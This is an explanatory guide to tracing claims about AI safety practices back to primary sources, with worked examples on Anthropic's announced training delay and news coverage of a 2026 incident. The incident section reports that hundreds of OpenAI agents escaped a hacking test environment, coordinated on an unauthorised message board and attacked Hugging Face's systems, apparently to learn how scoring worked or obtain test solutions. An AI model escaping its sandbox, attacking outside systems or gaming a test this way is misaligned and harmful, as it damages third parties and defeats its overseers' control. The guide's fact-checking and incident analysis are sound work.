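# Tracing claims about AI safety practices to verifiable primary sources

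## What is a primary source for a claim about AI safety, and what can it prove?

Claims about AI safety practices are statements about what AI developers do, or promise to do, to keep their systems from causing harm. A company may say that it tests new models for their usefulness to bioterrorists, that it has tightened security around its computers, or that it judges the remaining danger to be low. Critics dispute such claims, and lawmakers make their own about what companies must now do. Most people encounter these claims second-hand, in a news story, newsletter or speech. Tracing a claim means finding its primary source, the document or record in which it first appeared. Checking whether the claim is true is a separate task, because an authentic document may contain a false statement.

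*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is an early treatment of the problem. Many technology companies had by then adopted ethics principles, but Brundage and colleagues objected that the principles were not binding and that outsiders had little means of judging whether a company's conduct matched them. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. In practice, the claim must be precise enough to test, and someone other than its author must have enough access to the evidence to test it. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. "We postponed a training run by six weeks" is more precise but may still be untestable, because only the company's staff can see the schedule. Brundage and colleagues conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

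### Four kinds of claim

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) lists nine types of safety claim, from claims about a document's scope to claims about monitoring after release. For finding and weighing sources, it works better to divide claims into four kinds: promises about the future, descriptions of what was done, test results, and judgements of risk. The evidence a claim needs depends mostly on which of these it is.

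A promise describes what a company intends to do. OpenAI promises to publish information about its safety testing whenever it makes a major deployment, but reserves the right to summarise or withhold details to protect intellectual property or safety. Samadi observes that this promise commits OpenAI to disclosing information but provides no evidence about any particular model, and that OpenAI partly decides for itself which deployments count as major.

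Descriptions are claims about past or current conduct. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. People inside Anthropic know whether that was true.

A test result is a report of what a model did under stated conditions, such as failing to break into a simulated company network in twenty attempts with a given set of tools. Readers need to know how the testers ran the test, what they compared the model with, and how hard they tried to draw out its best performance (called elicitation), because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless.

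Judgements of risk go beyond all of this and draw a conclusion about danger. Amodei wrote in the same essay that people can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Anthropic's internal records could not settle that dispute, because the two disagree about what the available evidence implies for the future.

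Authors often combine different kinds of claim in one sentence. For example, "We held the model back until its safeguards were adequate" describes a delay and judges the safeguards, and confirming the dates verifies only the description. It helps to separate such claims before looking for sources, because each may need a different one.

### The documents that carry them

Developers put most of their promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Staff have to apply these policies, but the companies also write them for governments, customers and critics.

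When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card for researchers, business customers and journalists. Most test results appear there, along with descriptions of the model's safeguards. A risk report covers more, because in it the developer argues how dangerous its models and practices are at a given date, including models that only its own staff use. It therefore contains the developer's fullest judgements of risk. Anthropic issued a risk report in February 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, links to an August report that the company redacted before publication.

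Companies and industry bodies publish white papers to explain or promote an approach, often to customers and lawmakers, and usually no outsider reviews them. Legislatures write statutes for the people bound by them and for the courts and regulators who will enforce them. A statute's text establishes a duty but is not evidence that anyone has complied with it. In third-party assessments, outside bodies examine a developer's models or practices. When this work needs confidential material, the company typically grants access under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

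A document of any of these types can be well made and still leave its central claim unsupported. Samadi therefore scores a document's quality under eight headings, such as the threat it addresses and the safeguards it describes, and rates confidence in the evidence separately. High confidence requires public methods and some meaningful outside challenge or replication. Confidence is low when a claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or future evidence.

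### Primary, secondary and tertiary sources

For claims about AI safety, a primary source is the document or record in which a statement, result or rule first appears, issued by whoever made it. A secondary source, such as a news story or a review, reports or interprets a primary one. Tertiary sources compile and summarise the others; Ohio State University's *Types of Sources* gives encyclopedias, bibliographies and most textbooks as examples. The distinction between primary and secondary sources comes from the study of history, and librarians, scientists and journalists each have their own version of it.

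Which of these labels fits a document depends on the claim it is used to support. The same textbook notes that sources *become* primary through how someone uses them, and Wikipedia's no original research policy likewise allows that a source may be primary for one statement and secondary for another. Lifland's post is a secondary source for what Amodei wrote and the primary source for Lifland's own forecasts. A newspaper article is secondary for a company's test results and primary for the words of a person the reporter interviewed.

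What a primary source can prove depends on the kind of claim. A company makes a promise by publishing it, so the text of its safety framework, in the version in force on a given day, is complete proof that it made the promise. The same goes for a statute and the duty it creates. A document that describes events is testimony about them. Anyone can check the document's existence, wording and date, but these don't prove that the events happened as described. Test results are also testimony, although other people may be able to repeat the test. A published judgement of risk proves that its author claims to hold that judgement and, if the author is thorough, what the reasons are.

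Wikipedia's editors set a similar limit. They regard a primary source as generally the best source for its own contents, but permit its use only for plain descriptive statements that any educated person could confirm by reading it. They also warn that primary sources "may or may not be independent", and in AI they frequently are not. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public information about advanced AI systems rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough to tell whether a developer has softened or withheld bad findings, so a reader may not find these facts even in the original system card.

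### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, published on his personal website, is an easily found primary source for a simple claim. He wrote that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". (Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data.) He explained that the delay was mainly to allow time to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). No safety or security incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reproduces the whole passage.

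The essay proves that Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay, on that date and for those stated reasons. A journalist who writes "Anthropic announced a delay" needs no other source. "Anthropic delayed" is a stronger claim and rests on the company's word. Within hours, reporters had moved from the first claim to the second. The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, presupposes with the verb "reveals" that the delay was real. Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, also states the delay as fact, though its opening sentence names the essay as the source.

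The stronger statement is true only if Anthropic planned to start in November, held off for the sake of safety, and did not start until January. On 30 November, the wait until January was still in the future, so the statement was partly a promise, although it reads as a description. The passage gives only months, so the delay could be anywhere from less than five weeks (30 November to 1 January) to thirteen weeks (1 November to 31 January). An outsider would need the original start date to confirm a delay of six weeks.

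On LessWrong, a commenter using the name Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from a convenient description of ordinary business. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would sacrifice the company's credibility for very little gain, or that an employee would expose it. Those are fair reasons to think Amodei would not invent a delay, but they are weaker against Archimedes's suggestion that the dates were real and the motive was described flatteringly. The essay is equally consistent with a real pause and with ordinary business, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

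The other measures that Amodei announced are not independent evidence for the stated motive. Rojas reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety-related projects, and one LessWrong commenter cited the reassignments as a sign that this was more than a mere delay. The reassignments would make the motive more believable if they happened, but the evidence for them is the same essay.

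The AI Futures Project's estimate needs similar care because it takes Anthropic's announced delay as an input. On 1 December Lifland published the group's calculation that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, and added that the model probably underestimated the effect slightly. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland's group had no stake in flattering Anthropic and found much to criticise in the essay, but its post is still not independent evidence of a pause. The forecasters calculated how much difference the delay would make if Anthropic waited as announced, so they would have reached the same figure even if Anthropic had never changed its plans.

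The estimate also helps test Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That claim is a judgement, which an outsider can examine without inside access. Amodei compares six weeks with a company's lead over its rivals, while Lifland considers the effect on when dangerous systems arrive. Six weeks may be a large share of that lead but hardly change the arrival date. Lifland's measure seems more relevant to a reader who cares more about safety than about Anthropic's fortunes.

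The November announcement was more specific than most, but it was not verifiable as published. Evidence that the delay happened would have to come from inside the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to materials including training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor with the allocation records for November and December, and the plans that preceded them, could probably establish quickly whether the delay happened. Anthropic had already argued in June 2026 that an industry-wide pause would need a credible way for laboratories to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In September, after an earlier, temporary slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune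 (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions.

### Ranking sources

People in many fields have tried to rank their sources, and medicine has the best-known ranking. The modern movement for evidence-based medicine began with a 1992 article that urged doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how the body works, and more on clinical research. *Expertise in evidence-based medicine* describes the pyramid of methods that grew out of this movement, in which doctors place more trust in the types of evidence on higher layers. Randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides which patients receive a treatment, are usually at the top, though some versions place systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, above them. The version in *Effectiveness of Pilates exercise in treating people with chronic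 low back pain*, adapted from a national research council's, runs from systematic reviews of randomised trials down to case series, which describe a series of patients without a comparison group.

In that version, a review that draws on weaker studies as well as trials receives the grade of its weakest study. By the same reasoning, a careful forecast built on an unconfirmed announcement provides only as much evidence about the delay as the announcement does.

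Wikipedia's editors rank publications where doctors rank methods. Peer-reviewed journals come first in their list of the most reliable sources, and mainstream newspapers last, on the principle that reliability grows with the number of people who check the facts and scrutinise the writing. They prefer secondary sources to primary ones, whereas historians go back to primary sources whenever they can. Of self-published material, which would include Amodei's essay and nearly every system card, they are wary. Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets an editor use it as evidence about its own author on five conditions:

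- the material is neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim;
- it makes no claims about third parties;
- it makes no claims about events unrelated to the author;
- nobody has reasonable grounds to doubt that it is authentic;
- the article does not rest mainly on such sources.

The delay passage does well on authenticity and relevance. It does less well on self-service, since a voluntary sacrifice for safety is about the most flattering thing an AI company can report about itself. Its remarks on the gaps between rival companies are also claims about third parties. An editor applying these rules could safely write that Amodei announced a delay, but should hesitate to claim more.

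Ranking sources by closeness to the event and ranking them by independence both have merit, but neither can serve as a fixed order for claims about AI safety, because the people best placed to know what a developer did also have the most to gain from a favourable account. Amodei knows whether a training run began in November, which no journal referee does. He also acknowledges in the essay that a reputation for caution benefits his company. He writes that many recruits joined because they knew Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. Investors may too. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence. Ranking by closeness would put the essay first, while ranking by independence could put an anonymous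 commenter with no knowledge of Anthropic's schedule ahead of its chief executive.

Medicine has the same problem even with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials and rank at the top of its evidence pyramid. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* describes an earlier comparison, by the same researchers, of drug-company-supported meta-analyses with reviews of the same drugs by Cochrane, a non-profit network. The numerical results were similar, but the industry-supported papers were less rigorous and more often recommended the new drug. The companies' interest showed more in the recommendations than in the numbers, which suggests that a reader may reasonably accept the scores in a system card and still be cautious about the developer's conclusion that the model is safe enough. However, trials are so expensive that industry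 runs many of them, and *Randomized controlled trials* warns that negative results from industry-sponsored trials tend to go unreported. The published results may therefore be misleading as a whole even if each number is correct.

Doctors have responded by treating rank as a starting point. Under a system called GRADE, which *The clinical value of acupuncture combined with Wenjing decoction* summarises, evidence from randomised trials starts as high quality, and reviewers mark it down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect relevance, imprecision, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also mark evidence up, for instance when the effect is very large. This is a considerable improvement, but an author's stake in the result is not one of the five grounds for marking down, so it counts only if it shows up in one of them.

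*'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*, a study of the evidence cigarette companies submitted to a British government consultation on packaging, judged each item separately on its independence from the industry, the nature of the evidence, and how it was published. A high mark on one criterion therefore could not hide a low mark on another. By these criteria, Amodei's passage is wholly dependent on the company, first-hand, and self-published.

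A company's self-interest does not make every part of its statement equally doubtful. In explaining the delay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic now required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Companies do not usually volunteer that their security falls short of what they want, so this admission deserves more belief than the rest of the announcement. It may deserve only a little more, because a company that relies on a reputation for candour can also benefit from admissions.

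The order of preference therefore has to change with the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Best source | Next best | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The text of the safety framework or other commitment, in the version in force on the date in question | A dated public statement by a senior officer of the company | That the company will keep the promise |
| Description of what was done | Findings of an independent outsider who has seen the company's internal records | The company's own first-hand, dated statement | That the action made anyone safer |
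| Test result | A repetition of the test by independent testers who publish their method | The developer's system card, with full conditions and scores | That the model would behave the same way under other conditions, or with more skilled elicitation |
| Judgement of risk | The developer's risk report, read beside a review by independent experts who have seen the unredacted evidence | An independent critique based on public documents | That the risk is in fact as low, or as high, as the author believes |

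## How do you trace a claim back to its source, and what changes along the way?

Claims often reach readers through a chain of retellings, in which a reporter summarises the primary source and other writers summarise the reporter's account. To trace a claim, you work back along that chain to the exact sentence in the source and compare it with the last writer's version.

An incident from July 2026 is good to practise on because so many people wrote about it. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. (An agent is a model that carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a command line.) Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month later, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported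 that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face "over a six-day period in July", and credited METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their risks. The figure of 700 does come from METR, but METR did not give six days as the length of the attack.

### The steps of a trace

1. Copy the claim word for word and split it into parts that could be true or false separately. The Examiner's sentence contains a number (700), an action (attacking directly), a duration (six days) and an attribution (METR found it).
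2. Follow the citations upstream. Open the source that the account names, then any source that this one relies on, until you reach the people who did the counting, testing or deciding. If there is no link, search for the most unusual figure together with the name of the organisation.
3. Find the passage. A link to a long report supports nothing until someone has located the sentence, and the same figure may appear as "700", "~700" or "roughly 700". Read the footnotes and the section on limitations too.
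4. Note which version you have read, and its date.
5. Compare the two wordings for scope (what and whom the statement covers), date, number, denominator (the total of which the number is a part) and strength.
6. Save an archived copy of both pages.
7. Record the result in a claim ledger, a table that links each claim to the passage behind it.

Splitting the claim into parts before opening the source helps a reader check all of it. A reader who goes straight to METR's report will find the 700 on an early page, feel reassured and stop without checking the six days. Some traces fail because the chain ends in a dead link or in two articles that cite each other. The ledger entry is then "no source found", which doesn't mean that the claim is false.

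### Unfamiliar sites on the way

Following links upstream often leads to a site the reader has never heard of. Most people then study the site's design, "About" page and references. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small breakaway group with a similar name. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only about half the historians and a fifth of the students did.

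The historians and students mostly read "vertically", staying on the page and trusting it because of its logo and scholarly tone. The fact-checkers scanned the page quickly, then opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in much less time. The sample was small, but a larger field study from 2022 suggests the skill can be taught. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues had high school teachers give six 50-minute lessons on it. Among the 499 students tested, those who took the lessons improved significantly more than a matched control group.

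Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false articles. Aslett and colleagues found this in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), in which they encouraged some people to search before judging a news article. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality pages. These results are compatible with Wineburg and McGrew's, since investigating a publisher is a different task from searching for a story. Searching for a false story's own wording tends to find other sites that repeat it, so it is safer to search for the name of the organisation behind the page.

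### Tracing the 700 agents

The number comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, the day before the Examiner's story. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did the work partly at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact the text. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Of these agents, 700 "went on to participate in the attack on Hugging Face".

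The number matches the source, but the newspaper added the word "directly". Agents took on different jobs in the attack, with some coordinating others, and METR did not claim that each of the 700 broke into a server. The newspaper did have good grounds for writing "attacked", because METR used that verb in a heading.

The denominator needs more care. The 700 agents are a little under 60% of those that used the board. METR also gives a figure of over 90%, but that is the share of agents active on the board at the height of the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so 700 is at most a few per cent of the total. All three proportions are correct, and a writer could choose among them to alarm or reassure readers.

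Other accounts changed the claim in different ways. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) states in its summary that roughly 700 agents found a way to communicate, but METR's figure is about 1,200. A popular retelling, *The Hugging Face Incident*, states that 700 agents "hacked into the private computers" of the company. A more cautious note on the same site, close to METR's wording, states that roughly 700 transcripts "showed evidence" that the agent had participated.

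### How long did the attack last?

Hugging Face first announced the incident on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose model was responsible. It published a fuller analysis, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison gave yet another duration in his summary of that analysis, also titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026).

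| Account | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | "Over a weekend" | Movement through its internal systems |
| Hugging Face, 27 July | About two and a half days | Time inside its systems |
| Hugging Face, 27 July | 9 July, 02:28, to 13 July, 14:14 UTC | All the actions it could recover, including preparation elsewhere |
| Willison, 28 July | Five days, "Thursday 8th to Monday 13th July" | The whole campaign |
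| METR, 26 August | 11 to 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face |
| METR, 26 August | 7 to 13 July | The period on which the investigation mostly focused |
| Washington Examiner, 27 August | Six days | The attack on Hugging Face |

Most of these periods agree once it is clear what each one measures. METR dates the first successful reading of files from Hugging Face's servers to about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came about 2.4 days later, which matches the company's "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", as quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The longer period in the company's analysis is about four and a half days. Willison's dates contain a small error, since 8 July was a Wednesday and Thursday was the 9th. Counting from the 9th gives five days.

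The Examiner's figure of six days doesn't match any measurement of the attack. Even counting from 10 July, when some agents were already seeking access to private datasets, gives only four calendar days. METR reports that its investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and the main message board was in use on six calendar dates, from 8 to 13 July. The reporter may have taken the figure from either, but doesn't explain it in the article.

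The error also misrepresents how long the agents took part. Hundreds of them joined the attack around midday on 11 July, and a large fraction of those on the board stopped running at about 01:30 the next morning, so many of the 700 took part for less than a day. "Roughly 700 agents attacked over a six-day period" suggests that they kept attacking throughout the six days.

An earlier story in the same newspaper, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), had presented the length of the intrusion as a delay before the attack. According to that story, an agent spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's system before launching the attack, and took more than 17,600 actions in total. The two and a half days were the intrusion itself, and some of the actions came before it. The daily counts reproduced in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline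 of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions, including 4,914 on 9 and 10 July. The agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July, according to Dubach (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

The July story also referred to "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently because OpenAI had said that two models were involved, but one model can run as thousands of agents at once. When the newspaper reported in August that 700 agents had attacked "instead of one or two", part of the contrast came from its own earlier mistake. Hugging Face was also partly responsible, because it had written of "an autonomous AI agent" in the singular.

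### How firm is METR's number?

METR presents the 700 as an estimate. Its investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, and believed that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and an unknown fraction appeared to stop too early. According to the captions of several graphs, the timestamps are "reconstructed and may have some small error", but a small error could hardly make an attack of two or three days look like one of six.

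The classification of the records is a larger source of doubt. METR had far too much text for three people to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early draft of a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Missing records would tend to make 700 too low, while careless classification could make it too high or too low. "Roughly 700" is therefore a fair summary, but a headline that drops "roughly" overstates the precision of the figure.

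METR's count of the agents is also the only one. The Examiner reported that OpenAI gave no number of agents in its own technical report but called METR's figure accurate. That agreement is some evidence for the figure, since OpenAI had every reason to object if it was inflated. But METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied, so the company's agreement is not a second count. Hugging Face's analysis counts actions, so it can't confirm the number of agents either.

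The dates are better supported, but the investigations behind them were not wholly separate, because METR took some technical details of the attack from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines. The accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR is the better source on motive because it had read the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer their reasoning from their actions. Hugging Face's own logs are the better source for the time the agents spent inside its systems.

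### Recording the result

A ledger for this trace might begin as follows. For each passage, a working copy would also need the web address, an archived copy and the date you read it.

| Claim | Passage behind it | What changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, August) | METR: 700 of about 1,200 agents "went on to participate" | "Directly" added | Assessed |
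| The attack lasted six days (Washington Examiner, August) | METR: it began on 11 July and wound down on 12 and 13 July | Duration | Contradicted |
| About 700 agents found a way to communicate (InfoQ) | METR: about 1,200 did | Number moved to another group | Contradicted |
| An agent was inside for two and a half days before attacking (Washington Examiner, July) | Hugging Face: the intrusion lasted about two and a half days | Duration became a delay | Contradicted |
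| Five datasets held challenge solutions (Hugging Face, early wording) | Hugging Face, later wording: names and files "suggest a connection" | Weaker wording | Corrected |

Dubach applies four labels to the incident: "confirmed", "assessed", "corrected" and "unknown". The last three are useful here. "Assessed" marks a named source's interpretation of stated evidence, "corrected" marks a claim that a later dated statement has changed, and "unknown" marks a question that the investigation has not settled. A ledger of other people's statements also needs the label "contradicted".

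Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, add a column for the falsifier, the finding that would overturn the entry. For the first row, it might be a recount showing that many of the 700 had only discussed the attack. Filling in this column is a good test of the person keeping the ledger, since an entry that nothing could overturn is probably too vague. They also describe how a ledger becomes outdated when an editor strengthens the wording of a claim after someone has approved it. The evidence and approval are authentic but belong to the earlier version, so the published sentence has no support. The remedy is to check the final wording again.

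### Corrections, silent edits and archived copies

The last row of the ledger exists only because other people had copied Hugging Face's text. One reader's summary, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, preserves an early version, in which the only customer content the agents had reached was "challenge solutions stored in five datasets". The challenges came from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. By 3 August the passage had changed. The version quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* refers to five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. The change turned a statement of what the datasets contained into an inference from their names and files.

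Dubach found the edit, dated 30 July, along with another that clarified how long the attack had lasted. A dated correction records what the author first claimed, when the claim changed and, ideally, why. If the author changes the text without noting it, anyone who quoted the old wording accurately will look as though they made it up.

Hugging Face's edits are somewhere in between. The company keeps the text of its blog on GitHub, a site that stores every version of a file, so anyone can see what changed and on which day. But the post is still dated 27 July, and a reader who doesn't follow the link to GitHub may not realise that the text has changed. The Examiner's story of 29 July carries an update time about an hour and a half after publication. This shows that something changed, but not what, so it doesn't help a reader decide whether an earlier quotation was right.

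Changes of this kind are common. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues compared web pages cited in scholarly articles with archived copies from around the time of citation, and found that about three-quarters had changed. The Pew Research Center reported in *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were no longer available ten years later. A changed page is harder to notice than a missing one, so it can mislead even a careful reader.

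The usual protection is to save the page in a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores a timestamped copy at a permanent address. A public copy is better evidence than a screenshot because the person making the claim could not have doctored it. Some pages archive badly, including those behind paywalls or dependent on scripts. Hugging Face's animated replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), opens with a counter at zero of 17,613 actions, and a static copy may show little more than that. A screen recording or printed PDF is a sensible backup for such pages.

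### How often do citations misstate their sources?

Careful writers also make mistakes like those in the Hugging Face coverage, and not just rarely. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have repeatedly checked journal articles against the works they cite. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies. About 25% of the citations covered misrepresented the source in some way, and about 12% contained a major error, such as citing a work that fails to support the statement or even contradicts it. Fewer than one in six of the problems came from citing a secondary source in place of the original. Most were in citations to the right kind of document, so tracing a claim requires checking what the document says as well as finding it.

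Later estimates are lower. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, estimated an error rate of 14.5%, partly because of a different denominator. Many earlier studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references examined, but an article may cite one reference several times, so Mogull divided by the number of quotations. Baethge and Jergas returned to the subject in 2025 with 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations, and put the error rate at about 17%, with major errors at 8%. They found no sign of improvement over the years. The studies differ a good deal, so the exact percentages matter less than the rough finding that about one citation in six is wrong, even in journals with editors and referees. News stories and blog posts about AI are written under different pressures, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate.

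### When an AI assistant supplies the citation

Many people now begin a trace by asking an AI assistant where a claim comes from. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested nearly this task in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (2025). They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. More than half the answers from Grok 3 and from Google's Gemini led to invented or broken addresses.

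The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a larger test of answers about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious problem with sources in 31%. The totals deserve some caution because the graders work for broadcasters, which compete with these assistants for audiences. But the figure for sources is easier to trust than a grade for balance, because anyone can check whether a linked page contains the statement.

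An invented citation is fairly easy to catch, since nobody can find the work. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 citations. About a fifth were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is only around one paper in a hundred, but it shows that invented references can get past expert reviewers. GPTZero had an interest in finding them, though others can easily confirm that a reference is invented.

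When a cited document exists but doesn't support the claim, the error is harder to notice than when the document is made up. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources LLMs cite support their answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

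The models tested in 2025 are now old, and their error rates should not be applied to the assistants of late 2026. A newer experiment suggests that part of the difficulty remains. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models a folder of specially written financial documents and 41 questions, and required each answer to list the files it relied on. The models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant files, and 68% to 81% when it also held many irrelevant ones. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 71% on the questions that required the longest chains of linked look-ups. Sánchez graded the answers but not the lists of files, and warns that several of the conclusions depend on the grading method. Still, the experiment resembles tracing a safety claim more closely than most tests do, because the evidence for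 such a claim is often in a footnote to one of several long reports.

Sánchez proposes a "receipt" for every statement, a pointer to the specific evidence behind it. The assistant only has to name the document and passage, which the reader can then open and compare with the statement. The Examiner's sentence would need separate receipts for the 700 and the six days, and the assistant would have found no passage to cite for the six days.

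## How do you read a company's published safety policy?

The central promises in a company's safety framework are conditional. The company commits to add safeguards or stop if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Many of these frameworks grew out of a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies agreed to publish them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one and six that had not.

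The parts to look for are the danger thresholds, the tests that would show a threshold has been reached, the safeguards that would then apply, the people who decide, and the exceptions.

### Taking a framework apart

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good policy to practise on because it has all five parts. Its second version, from April 2025, was still the one outside experts graded in June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies.

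OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI defines the "severe harm" it wants to prevent as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Most companies define such harm less precisely, but even OpenAI doesn't state what probability of it would be acceptable. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is unusually measurable. It is reached when AI makes a generation's progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Other companies' thresholds tend to be phrases like "meaningful uplift", with no definition of "meaningful".

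For detection, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It may follow them with "deep dives", such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from the tests to the thresholds, so someone reading a system card can't tell which score would put a model over a threshold.

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI gives examples, but calls them "potential safeguards" and doesn't commit to any particular one.

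A safety policy that names who makes decisions helps in tracing claims, because that person or committee can later answer for a decision. At OpenAI, leadership decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership can reject it or decide without the group, and a board committee may reverse leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. Google DeepMind refers only to the "appropriate governance function", and xAI does not define who decides.

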